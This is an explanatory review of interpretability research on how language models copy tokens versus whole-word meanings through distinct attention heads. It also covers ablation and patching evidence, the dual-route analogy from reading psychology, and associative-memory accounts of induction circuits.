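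A correlation of 0.44 is modest, since a straight line would explain only about 19% of the variation. Some of the looseness is expected. Last-token scores were lower overall, and Feucht and colleagues point out that a model may guess "windowpane" from "window" and "p" alone. A concept head could then find the meaning at "p" and split its attention between that token and the last one. The token scores aren't tightly linked to attention either, although that link was already well established.

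### Four models

Feucht and colleagues ran the tests on four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. Concept heads clustered in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. This order fits the proposed mechanism, because a concept head has to come after detokenization but leave enough layers to turn the word back into tokens. A token head can raise the logit of the next token directly, so it can come later.

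| Model | Training text, in tokens | Correlation between the two copying scores | Overlap among the top heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2 trillion | negative | little |
| Llama-3-8b | over 15 trillion | none | little |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | negative | somewhat more |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | negative | somewhat more |

The copying scores suggest that copying tokens and copying whole words are separate roles, since a head that was good at one was not usually good at the other. But each model had a few heads that were good at both, which a negative correlation across all heads can hide. The separation was least clear in Pythia-6.9b, which was trained on far less text than the other models. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two functions may still be partly fused in that model.

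### What such small effects can establish

Head 14.1 (head 1 in layer 14) had the highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b, at 0.0011, so patching it raised the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. The next-highest score was about ten times smaller.

A head with a small score can still play an important role. The patch changes one head out of about a thousand, and later layers have to carry its effect to the next position. A small rise in probability can also be a large relative change. If "ax" starts at 0.0001, a rise of 0.0011 makes it twelve times as likely. Feucht and colleagues found that concept heads work together, so in later experiments they intervened on as many as 80 at a time.

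The averaging is a more serious problem. The score is an average over 1,024 concepts, so if the probability of one concept's second token rose from 0 to 1, that concept alone would contribute almost 0.001, nearly the whole score of the top head. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average can't rule out that a few concepts account for most of the score. Head 14.1 also has a second function. In both Llama models, the top concept head was also by far the strongest function vector head, which means that its output carries information about which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate. The ranking is therefore more useful than the scores themselves, and it needs support from tests that don't use these tiny probabilities, such as the attention patterns and Feucht and colleagues' ablation and translation experiments.

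A third test uses only the heads' weights. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the combined output and value matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

$$L=\sum_{h\in C_{80}}W_O^{h}\,W_V^{h}$$

Multiplying a word's vector by $L$ extracts what these heads would copy if they attended to it. Feucht and colleagues tested this on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest vector should be Beijing. Accuracy was 80% with the transformed vectors and 47% with the originals. The concept heads worked best for capital cities and family words, while a matrix built from the token heads worked best when the spelling changed, as in "code" and "coding". So the two sets, which include low-ranked heads with tiny individual scores, extract different information. For comparatives such as "big" and "bigger", however, neither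 set did better than the sum of all heads in the model.

Feucht and colleagues used the same kind of matrix to show that what concept heads copy depends on context. They applied it to the last token of "cardinals" in several prompts and converted the result into words, which related to sports, Catholicism or birds depending on the prompt.

### Mixed heads and untested concepts

Some heads fit neither category neatly. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b had the third-highest token copying score, but it also attended to "ane" in the "windowpane" example. Head 13.23 was a concept head that also attended to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word.

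Heads may normally mix several attention patterns. Oskin classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from novels, using twelve categories such as "previous token" and "token after the last occurrence of the current one". The median head gave only 23% of its attention to its top category, not counting attention sinks. Oskin considers the results consistent with two routes, but the study ablated no heads, so it can't show what any of them contributes. It does suggest that "token head" and "concept head" describe what a head does most strongly in a particular test.

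The patching test also doesn't show how concept heads find the right word. The random tokens before "waxwing" repeat exactly, so an ordinary token match is enough to locate it. In a translation or paraphrase, there may be no such match. Oskin found a related ability in 16 Mistral heads that copy from earlier occurrences of the current token. When these heads correctly chose a different occurrence from the one with the longest matching text, the tokens before it usually didn't match at all, but they often came from the same scene or concerned the same person. This is evidence that the heads search by content, although Oskin didn't test whether they carry whole words.

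The choice of concepts is another limitation. The concept copying score can't test whether a head carries the meaning of a single-token word, because such a word has no second token. The 1,024 concepts were also all subjects of factual statements, and most were names. Feucht and colleagues relied on the token-erasure results to argue that models treat names and other multi-token words alike, but those results cover only the two Llama models and names whose facts the models could already recall.

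*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) tested the idea on a different kind of unit, the link between a person's occupation and the pronoun a text uses for them. It used new datasets to find concept-copying and token-copying heads, then ablated them. The results supported a concept-copying route in identifiable heads, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where ablating the selected heads did no more damage than ablating random ones. The paper suggests that the route is more spread out in that model. Feucht and colleagues did find concept heads in the closely related Llama-3-8b, so which heads matter may depend on what the model has to copy.

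## What models lose when either copying route is removed

Psychologists have proposed that people can read a word aloud in two ways. On the lexical route, a reader recognises the whole word and recalls its meaning and sound. On the sublexical route, a reader converts letters into sounds by rule, which also works for made-up words such as "mave". Feucht and colleagues borrowed the name of their model from this theory, as well as the theory's main form of evidence, which comes from people with brain damage.

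In 1966 John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He understood the words but couldn't use their letters, a condition called deep dyslexia. In 1973 they described the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, in which people can read a word only by sounding it out.

Together these conditions form a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs the first task and spares the second, and another kind does the reverse. Psychologists have often concluded from this pattern that the two tasks depend on separate parts of the mind. Either condition alone would be weaker evidence. If all patients had deep dyslexia, sounding out words might just be harder than understanding them, so that any damage would affect sounding out first. Difficulty can't explain both conditions, because each task would have to be harder than the other.

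### Removing one set of heads at a time

Researchers can choose which parts of a language model to damage. Feucht and colleagues gave models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that matched it item by item but broke off after "10.", leaving the model to supply the last word. In one task the first list was in French and the second in English, so the model had to translate a word such as "saumons" (salmon). Other tasks asked for synonyms, antonyms or the same words in capitals. Two tasks used identical lists, made of English words in one task and random tokens such as "any insp" in the other.

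Each task had 1,024 prompts, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right. For tasks where the lists differed, Feucht and colleagues left out word pairs that shared a first token, since a model could get these right by copying from the first list.

They then took the two rankings of heads from their patching tests, one for copying tokens and one for copying whole words, and ablated the top heads of one ranking at a time. At every position in the prompt, they replaced each head's output with its average over 1,024 ordinary documents. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

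| Task | Example | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense copying | "any insp" to "any insp" | works | fails |
| Translation | "chiens" to "dogs" | fails | works |
| Synonyms and antonyms | "messy" to "neat" | fails | works |
| English copying | "coin" to "coin" | works | works |
| Capitals | "coin" to "COIN" | works | works |

("Works" means that accuracy stayed near its original level, which was low for synonyms, and "fails" that it fell sharply as more heads were removed.)

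Two routes would produce this pattern, since a model has to copy nonsense token by token, has to translate by meaning, and can copy an English word either way. General damage can't explain the results, since each set of heads serves as a control for the other.

English copying might also survive the loss of the token heads because the ranking missed some of them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows how easily this can happen. It measured how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens when the block appears a second time. Five known induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of that improvement. Removing the whole group of connected heads they belonged to eliminated virtually all of it, although removing any one of the group's other heads had almost no effect. The same ablation gave similar results in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B.

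When Feucht and colleagues removed enough token heads from Llama-2-7b to stop it copying nonsense, it could still copy English. Any spare token heads should have been able to copy nonsense too, so the model probably used something other than exact token copying for English. Removing the token heads and concept heads together would test this more directly. If the model has only these two routes, it should then fail to copy English as well.

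### Paraphrases in place of copies

Removing the token heads also changes how a model repeats a sentence. Feucht and colleagues put a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* in the prompt twice and had Llama-2-7b continue. The intact model copied the sentence exactly. With the top 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased the sentence, leaving out "not without pleasure", replacing "in many cases" with "many times", and moving "a kind of opalescent light" to the end.

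Feucht and colleagues compare removing a model's token heads to deep dyslexia, since the model keeps the meaning but loses the exact words. The effect can extend beyond single words. Given a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, Llama-3-8b without its token heads wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

The other models did less well, and none of their rewritten programs was equivalent to the original. In Pythia-6.9b's version of the Nabokov sentence, the commentator finds his comments "in general, true", which isn't in the original. The model came much closer to the original when Feucht and colleagues removed only 16 heads and gave it more of the sentence's beginning.

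The models also had trouble copying whole lists of English words. Llama-3-8b copied the words but dropped the numbers, while Llama-2-7b put some of the words into sentences of its own. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of them and repeated lines such as "English to French". The models did well at English copying in the ten-word test, but that test is easier because it supplies the first nine words of the second list, which show the model what to do, instead of making it start the list itself.

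These are all individual outputs, and Feucht and colleagues chose 32 heads because that number usually produced paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether. The examples therefore show what the remaining heads can do but don't measure how often they do it.

### Moving a word without its language

Ablation shows that translation needs the concept heads but not what they contribute, so Feucht and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another. Each prompt contained five translated word pairs and then a new word to translate. The source prompt went from Spanish to Italian and ended with a word such as "niño" (child). The target prompt went from Japanese to Chinese and ended with a different word. They copied the outputs of the top concept heads at the last position of the source prompt, and repeated this for each of the ten tokens the model generated.

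The answer reveals what the heads carried:

| Word in the answer | Language of the answer | What the heads carried |
|---|---|---|
| source word | Italian | word and language |
| source word | Chinese | word only |
| target word | Italian | language only |
| target word | Chinese | neither |

Llama-2-7b tended to write the source word in Chinese, so the heads carried the meaning "child" in a form that later layers could express in a language absent from the source prompt. Patching about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads had the strongest effect, and ablating about that many also best separated translation from nonsense copying. According to Feucht, the patch succeeded almost 40% of the time. That is close to the model's ordinary accuracy on Japanese-Chinese translation, so many of the failures may come from its limited Chinese.

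Clément Dumas and colleagues had already got this kind of result by replacing the whole residual stream at a position with an average over several languages. The newer experiment traces the effect to a small set of heads. It also works in Llama-3-8b and with other combinations of languages, though not equally well.

### Heads that carry the task

Something else must tell the model to answer in Chinese. Eric Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), found heads whose output tells the model which task the examples in its prompt demonstrate. To find them, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then inserted one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became. Adding up the average outputs of the best heads gives a function vector:

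$$v_{\text{task}}=\sum_{h\in F}\bar a_h^{\text{task}}$$

where $F$ is the set of function vector heads and $\bar a_h^{\text{task}}$ is the average output of head $h$ on prompts that demonstrate the task. If the task was to give antonyms, adding this vector to the residual stream makes a model give antonyms in prompts that contain no examples.

Feucht and colleagues repeated their translation experiment with function vector heads. When they patched these heads' outputs from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated the German word into English instead of Russian. The patch changed the output language but not the word, which is the reverse of what patching the concept heads does.

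This contrast is not clear-cut. When Feucht and colleagues patched the function vector heads from Spanish-Italian into Japanese-Chinese, the answer did not switch to Italian. These heads also worked best in the language combination where the concept heads worked worst. English may be a special case too, since a model trained mostly on English could fall back on it whenever something disrupts the instruction to write Russian.

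*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that English is such a default. The researchers looked for heads that specify the output language by comparing normal example translations with examples in a mixture of languages. When they ablated the 1% of heads in Gemma-3-12B that mattered most for language, translation from English broke down and the model mixed several languages in one sentence, but it still wrote English when translating into English.

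They also found a second set of heads by replacing the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. This set overlapped little with the language heads. Of the heads in the top 5% of either set, 13% were in the top 5% of both. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each set to a prompt with no instructions made the model translate about as well as an explicit instruction did. Adding the outputs from only one set worked poorly.

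The second set is probably distinct from the concept heads. Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over many different sentences, so the average can't contain the meaning of the particular sentence to translate. It can only act as an instruction to preserve whatever the sentence means. Their result therefore shows that a task signal can have separate parts for the language and for the instruction to translate. This supports Todd's idea more than it supports concept copying.

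A closer parallel comes from models that answer questions about images. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) asked a model about one image in one language and about another image in a second language, then patched "language heads" from the first run into the second. The model named the second image's content in the first run's language in 95.3% of cases on one task and 87.6% on another. Holding the other late attention heads at their original values made little difference, so the feed-forward layers near the end seem to write the translated word. This matches Feucht and colleagues' proposal that the meaning and the choice of language arrive separately and later layers combine them.

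The function vector heads also make the original ablation results harder to interpret. Removing them damages translation, synonyms and antonyms too, because they carry information about which task to do. In both Llama models the same head has the highest function vector score and the highest concept score, so removing the concept heads also removes the strongest function vector head. That may cause some of the loss in translation. The overlap probably doesn't explain all of the loss, because the two scores are only weakly correlated across all heads and patching the two sets gives different results. But it does make patching better evidence than ablation that concept heads carry meaning.

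### The concept lens and vector arithmetic

Feucht and colleagues also used the concept heads to read meanings out of a model. Their concept lens, the summed matrix $L$ from the previous section, extracts what these heads would copy. Comparing the result with the model's output vectors turns it into words. In one example, the last token of "cardinals" gives "northern", which fits the bird name "northern cardinal". A token lens built from the token heads extracts information about spelling.

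The lens is an approximation because it ignores where the heads would attend and adds up heads from different layers as if they all read the same vector.

The follow-up on vector arithmetic tested whether the two lenses separate meaning from spelling. For an analogy such as Athens − Greece + China, Feucht and colleagues ran each word through Llama-2-7b after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to" and saved the vector $w$ at the word's last token. Then they multiplied the vectors by a lens $L$ and computed

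$$L w_{\text{Athens}}-L w_{\text{Greece}}+L w_{\text{China}}$$

The answer counted as correct if $Lw_{\text{Beijing}}$ was the nearest vector among those for all the words in the task. With the concept lens, accuracy on capital cities was about as high as the model's own accuracy when it sees five worked examples.

Both lenses can turn "cow" into its plural, "cows", which changes the meaning as well as the spelling. Only the token lens can turn "search" into "searches", where the ending marks agreement with the subject and adds little meaning. This fits the idea that the token lens extracts spelling and the other lens extracts meaning. The method's failures on verb forms such as "coding" are harder to interpret, because the nearest vector is often that of a word already in the sum.

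The paper's title refers to concept and token "subspaces", but neither lens projects onto a strict subspace, which would mean keeping some directions and discarding the rest. In Llama-2-7b, one head can write in at most 128 directions, while the residual stream has 4,096. Eighty heads could together cover all of them, since 80 × 128 = 10,240, and Feucht and colleagues found that their sum discards none. Keeping only the 256 strongest directions left accuracy on the arithmetic about the same, so most of the useful information fits into a much smaller space.

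### Are the routes independent?

Feucht and colleagues write that the two routes "operate independently". In the strict sense, this means that removing one leaves the other as it was. Llama-2-7b comes close to this on the ten-word lists, but the other models depart from it in different ways:

| Model | Departure from the Llama-2-7b pattern |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | Writing words in capitals depends on both sets of heads |
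| OLMo-2-7b | Removing concept heads also damages nonsense copying |
| Pythia-6.9b | Removing token heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms |

In all four models, removing the concept heads hurt tasks that depend on meaning much more than tasks that don't. In Pythia, however, removing the token heads also hurt translation, which should not happen if the two routes are separate. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, except that the routes may still be partly fused in this model. For OLMo, they suggest that some heads serve both routes. Removing its concept heads could also affect nonsense copying indirectly, by changing the input to token heads in later layers.

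The separation is also weaker for one-token words. Feucht and colleagues repeated the Llama-2-7b ablations with words of one, two and three tokens, using 256 prompts per task, to check that they weren't just distinguishing long words from short ones. With one-token words, removing the concept heads still hurt translation more than copying, but the gap was smaller than for longer words. They suggest that token heads can help with meaning in this case, which makes sense because the first token of a one-token word is also its last. A head that attends to the next token would therefore attend to the same place as one that attends to the end of the next word.

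The routes can also work against each other. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* tested models on short texts that call a technician "he" and later a customer "she", then require a pronoun for the technician. The paper treats retrieving the pair of technician and "he" as concept copying, and repeating the latest pronoun as token copying. Removing 11 concept heads cut OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads had little effect. Token copying was spread across more heads, and it took removing 72 of them to cut the same model's accuracy on the token-copying texts from 80% to 44%. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token-copying head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which the paper takes as a sign that the routes compete.

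Each of these accuracies comes from only 50 examples, and each set of heads was tested on the kind of text used to find it, so this isn't a double dissociation. Competition between the routes is still compatible with their being separate, because both add to the same logits. If one raises the logit for "he" and the other raises the logit for "she", removing either route makes the other's pronoun more likely.

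### Double dissociations without modules

A deeper objection comes from psychology. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) questioned whether a double dissociation requires separate modules. He trained a neural network to get from the spelling of words to their meanings. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it, and depended less on the forward connections from spelling. Damage to the forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. The usual reasoning would infer a separate module for each kind of word, but the network had no such modules, and all words used both sets of connections.

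*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* goes further, describing a network with a single route and a single mechanism that still produced apparent double dissociations. Random damage affects performance by varying amounts, and a few extreme cases happen to look like opposite deficits.

Some researchers doubted the two reading routes as well. Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg (1995), in *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords*, trained a single network that could pronounce both irregular and made-up words, abilities that dual-route theory assigns to different routes. Zorzi and colleagues (1998), in *2 Routes or One in Reading Aloud*, also built a neural network but kept two processes, with a simple two-layer network for turning spelling into sound. So a network model isn't by itself evidence against two routes. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't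 generally a reliable guide to the structure of the mind, and that each case needs other evidence.

The argument from random extremes is weak when applied to ablations in language models. Psychologists often notice patients because of their unusual deficits, but Feucht and colleagues ranked the heads with a separate test before measuring the damage, and they averaged over 1,024 prompts for each task.

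Plaut's example is more worrying because his two sets of connections did differ, but not in the way the deficits suggested. The two sets of heads could also differ in some way other than whether they copy tokens or meanings. Concept heads tend to sit in earlier layers than token heads. Translation might depend on early heads because it needs further processing after the copy, while nonsense copying might depend on late heads because it can send a token straight to the output. A single kind of copying, spread over many layers, could then produce a double dissociation.

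However, depth alone doesn't explain why the top token heads attend to "window" and the top concept heads to "ane" when the model is about to write "windowpane", or why one set of heads can carry "child" from a Spanish prompt into a Chinese answer. The case for two kinds of copying rests on these findings and the ablations. It is good for the Llama models and weaker for Pythia, and it doesn't require every head to belong to only one route.

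Training experiments can also test whether the routes are independent, by discouraging one before it forms. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for predicting tokens that simple token matching could supply. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% below that of an ordinary model, but concept heads and function vector heads still developed. On eight word-translation tasks, the model averaged 6.1% accuracy, against 4.3% for the ordinary model. The experiment shows that concept heads can form when the token route is much weaker than usual. It can't show that concept copying needs no token heads at all, because some token matching survived and the translation accuracies were very low.

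## The associative-memory account: the copying circuit as pairs stored in weight matrices

The ablation and patching experiments show what different heads copy, but not how weight matrices make a head search for a token and copy its successor. The associative-memory account describes this mechanism as a short series of lookups in those matrices.

### Three meanings of "associative memory"

The best-known associative memory is the network that John Hopfield described in 1982. It stores whole patterns, such as small black-and-white pictures, and recovers one from an incomplete version. According to *From Focused Thought to Reveries*, the network changes its state in ways that lower a quantity called energy until it settles into a stored pattern. *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding* describes attention as a special case of newer Hopfield networks. The stored patterns in that comparison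 are the vectors at earlier positions in the prompt, so the comparison concerns what attention retrieves from the text, not what the weights hold from training.

Bietti and colleagues use an idea from Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972). The memory stores pairs of vectors in a matrix and retrieves one from the other with a single multiplication. The two vectors can stand for different things, such as a landmark and a city. If the two vectors are the same, the matrix can also complete a pattern from part of it. In one of Kohonen's simulations, two 140-point pictures were stored in the same 4,000 memory elements, and presenting part of either picture brought back most of the rest.

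The third meaning comes from Geva and colleagues, who interpret a feed-forward layer as a set of key-value pairs. Their formula applies a function $f$ to each match, which lets the layer discard weak matches completely. Without $f$, the layer would be one of Kohonen's matrices, which can't do this.

### Storing and retrieving a pair

Let the vectors $u_i$ be cues and the vectors $v_j$ be the things to retrieve. The outer product $v_j u_i^\top$ is a matrix that contains every entry of $v_j$ multiplied by every entry of $u_i$. The memory is a weighted sum of such products:

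$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^\top$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between $u_i$ and $v_j$. If the cues have length 1 and are orthogonal (their dot products with each other are zero), multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ removes every term that belongs to another cue. If the $v_j$ also have length 1 and are orthogonal, the dot product of $v_j$ with the result is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$.

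Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let the cue for the Eiffel Tower be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the cue for the Colosseum $(0.8, -0.6)$. Let Paris be $(0.8, 0.6)$ and Rome $(-0.6, 0.8)$. With both strengths set to 1, the memory is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.64\\0.36&0.48\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.48&0.36\\0.64&-0.48\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the two entries of a vector. It turns $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0.8, 0.6)$, the vector for Paris, and $(0.8, -0.6)$ into $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the vector for Rome. Neither fact has its own entry in the matrix. The pairs appear only when the matrix is multiplied by the right vectors, which helps explain why facts are so hard to find by looking at a model's weights.

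Training can produce such matrices without anyone designing them. Bietti and colleagues looked at a matrix that connects fixed token embeddings $u_i$ to fixed output vectors $v_j$. They showed that each step of gradient descent, the standard training method, adds

$$\eta\sum_{i,j}p(i)\,\big[p(j\mid i)-\hat p(j\mid i)\big]\,v_j u_i^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $p(i)$ is how often token $i$ occurs, $p(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ follows $i$, and $\hat p(j\mid i)$ is the model's current prediction of $p(j\mid i)$. The step strengthens the pair "Barack Obama" if "Obama" follows "Barack" more often than the model predicts, and weakens it if "Obama" follows less often.

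### Interference between pairs

A space with $d$ dimensions contains at most $d$ mutually orthogonal nonzero vectors. Language models have many more tokens than dimensions, so their embeddings can't all be orthogonal, but they can be nearly so. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is a sum of $d$ terms, each about $1/d$ in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a total of about $1/\sqrt d$. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-2-7b, the total is about 0.016.

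Any overlap between cues causes what Kohonen called crosstalk. Suppose the cue for the Colosseum is $(1, 0)$ instead, so that its dot product with the Eiffel Tower's cue is 0.6. Presenting the Eiffel Tower's cue now retrieves Paris plus 0.6 times Rome. Paris scores 1 and Rome scores 0.6, so the memory still gives the right answer if only the highest score counts.

Suppose the memory holds $n$ pairs of random vectors. When the Eiffel Tower is the cue, an unrelated pair changes Rome's score by the product of two overlaps, one between the cues and one between the outputs. Each overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the product is about $1/d$. The contributions of $n$ such pairs have random signs, so they add up to about $\sqrt n/d$. The right answer scores about 1, so a matrix can hold far more than $d$ pairs before this noise becomes a problem.

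### How many pairs fit

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a $d\times d$ matrix can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is close to one pair per matrix entry. With exactly orthogonal vectors, the limit would be $d$. A plain sum of outer products achieves the $d^2$ scaling. Trained matrices also followed it when the researchers increased the number of pairs until accuracy fell below 99%. The proof assumes that every cue has a different answer. If many cues share an answer, the capacity may be as low as $d$.

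Later work found the exact limit. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, start from the noise of $\sqrt n/d$. The right answer has to beat the highest of $n-1$ wrong ones, and the highest of that many random scores is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times the typical size. Setting this equal to 1, the score of the right answer, gives

$$d^2 = 2n\log n$$

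where the logarithm is natural. Barnfield and colleagues proved that this is the limit for random vectors as $d$ and $n$ grow. If $d^2$ is above it by a fixed proportion, some matrix almost certainly retrieves every pair. If $d^2$ is below it by a fixed proportion, almost certainly no matrix does, even one designed for those particular vectors.

A plain sum of outer products needs $d^2$ to be about $8n\log n$, four times as much as the best matrix needs. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) explains the difference. In a plain sum, the scores of the right answers vary widely, so a few fall below the scores of wrong answers. The best matrix puts the score of each right answer just above the highest wrong score.

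For 4,096 dimensions, these formulas give about 630,000 pairs for the best matrix and about 170,000 for the plain sum, compared with 4,096 for orthogonal vectors. These figures are rough. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the limit is accurate only at very large sizes, and the matrices they trained stored more pairs than the formula predicts.

The original Hopfield network can store only about $0.14d$ patterns, but its task is harder because it must reproduce all $d$ entries of a pattern. A paired memory only has to rank the right answer first in a fixed list, as a language model does when it picks its most probable next token.

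Nichani and colleagues extended their result to a one-layer transformer that has to recall facts such as a country's capital. The transformer can store these facts in its feed-forward layer or in the value and output matrices of its attention heads, and small trained models could use one kind of storage in place of the other. This shows that large models could store facts in attention, but not that they do.

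### A task with two kinds of bigram

Bietti and colleagues' artificial texts, which combine fixed bigrams with trigger tokens, are sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters follow each other as often as they do in a collection of Shakespeare's writing. Within one sequence, a trigger $q_k$ always has the same successor $o_k$, which the researchers usually drew at random. The probability that $j$ follows $i$ in sequence $n$ is

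$$p_n(j\mid i)=\begin{cases}\pi(j\mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger}\\ 1 & \text{if } i=q_k \text{ and } j=o_k\\ 0 & \text{if } i=q_k \text{ and } j\neq o_k\end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ contains the ordinary bigram statistics. In one sequence, for example, "b" might follow every "a" and "s" every "t". In the next sequence "a" and "t" would have other successors. A model can't know a trigger's successor the first time, so the researchers measured accuracy only from the second occurrence onwards.

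They first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. It reached over 99% accuracy on these predictions when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and 95% when each sequence had its own triggers. A one-layer model reached only about 55%, which is much better than guessing among 65 characters but fits the earlier finding that one layer can't carry out induction reliably.

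The second-layer heads also differed. With fixed triggers, the head attended mainly to characters that had followed those triggers, whereas with changing triggers it responded to any repeated character. Elhage and colleagues' circuit works on random tokens, but Bietti and colleagues' fixed-trigger model shows that a head can instead learn to copy only after particular tokens, in which case the weights also store which tokens to match. Such a head might score poorly on Olsson and colleagues' test with random tokens.

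### The circuit written as matrices

To see what each matrix stores, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model. They left the embeddings, the output vectors and several matrices at their random starting values, and removed the query matrices, so each position's own vector serves as its query. The model also adds a position vector $p_t$ to the embedding of the token at each position $t$.

Let $e_k$ be the embedding of token $k$ and $o_k$ its output vector. As before, $P$ is the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. It is random here, so $Pe_k$ is a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to $e_k$ and can serve as the tag "preceded by $k$". Three matrices are then enough for the copying circuit:

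$$W_K^{(1)}=\sum_{t=2}^{T}p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top,\qquad W_K^{(2)}=\sum_{k\in Q}e_k\,(Pe_k)^\top,\qquad W_O^{(2)}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}o_k\,\big(W_V^{(2)}e_k\big)^\top$$

The numbers in brackets give the layer, $T$ is the length of the sequence, $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $Q$ contains every token that can be a trigger. A fourth matrix, the feed-forward layer, stores the ordinary bigrams:

$$W_F=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\pi(j\mid i)\;o_j\,e_i^\top$$

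All four have the form of $W$ above:

| Matrix | Cue | What it retrieves | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_K^{(1)}$ | a position | the next position | lets each token find the one before it |
| $W_K^{(2)}$ | the tag "preceded by $k$" | token $k$ | lets $k$ find what followed it earlier |
| $W_O^{(2)}$ | the second head's version of token $k$ | the output vector of $k$ | raises the logit of $k$ |
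| $W_F$ | the current token | output vectors of all tokens, weighted by log probability | predicts from ordinary bigrams |

Suppose A appears at position 5, B at position 6, and A again at position 40, where the model has to predict the next token.

1. At position 6, the stream contains $e_B+p_6$. The first layer multiplies the stream at position 5 by $W_K^{(1)}$, which turns $p_5$ into $p_6$. This matches the $p_6$ in the query, so the head attends to position 5 and adds the tag $Pe_A$ to the stream at position 6.
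2. At position 40, the query contains $e_A$. The second layer multiplies the stream at position 6 by $W_K^{(2)}$, which turns the tag $Pe_A$ into $e_A$. The two match, so the head attends to position 6. The other vectors at position 6 contribute only noise because $W_K^{(2)}$ has no pairs for them.
3. The head takes $e_B$ from position 6 and multiplies it by the random matrix $W_V^{(2)}$. Then $W_O^{(2)}$ turns the result into $o_B$, which raises the logit of B at position 40.
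4. The feed-forward layer finds $e_A$ in the stream at position 40 and adds $\log\pi(j\mid A)$ to the logit of every token $j$.

A match scores only about 1 in these formulas, which is too low to focus the attention. If one position scores 1 and the other 39 score 0, the softmax gives the matching position 6.5% of the weight. Multiplying $W_K^{(2)}$ by ten raises this to 99.8%. Training can also raise it by strengthening the stored pairs.

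Bietti and colleagues tested whether the trained matrices contained these pairs by presenting each cue and checking whether its intended partner had the highest score. The copying matrices learned the expected pairs, but some were weak, especially for late positions in $W_K^{(1)}$. Wang and Sato traced this weakness to storing a separate pair for every position. In their version, a single vector represents "one token back", and the previous-token head works equally well throughout the text.

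These formulas describe the standard circuit, in which $W_K^{(1)}$ belongs to the previous-token head, and $W_K^{(2)}$ and $W_O^{(2)}$ belong to the induction head. The associative-memory account keeps this circuit and adds a description of what the heads' weights contain.

### Two predictions in one set of logits

The induction head and the feed-forward layer both add to the same logits. Suppose the trigger "t" is followed by "s" in the current sequence, but in ordinary text it is followed by "h" 30% of the time and "s" 1% of the time. The feed-forward layer then puts the logit of "h" above that of "s" by $\log 30$, or about 3.4. The head has to add more than that to the logit of "s" for the model to predict "s". With the matrices as written above, it adds only about 1, so the model would predict "h".

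If the triggers are always the same, the feed-forward matrix can simply leave out all pairs whose cue is a trigger, so that the head alone determines the prediction after a trigger. But if any character can be a trigger, the model must predict the ordinary successors of "t" in some sequences and a special one in others. The head's output doesn't show which case applies, because the head copies after every repeated character.

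The trained model often followed the induction head, but it tended to prefer the ordinary predictions when the head's token was also one of the most likely successors in ordinary text. Bietti and colleagues mention this only as a tendency and give no figures.

The tendency makes statistical sense, because an unusual successor is good evidence that this sequence has its own rule, while a common one is hardly evidence at all. Suppose one character in twenty is a trigger, and a trigger's successor is equally likely to be any of the 65 characters. If a character's earlier successor ordinarily follows it 30% of the time, the probability that the character is a trigger is only about 0.3%. If the successor ordinarily follows it once in 10,000 times, the probability is about 89%.

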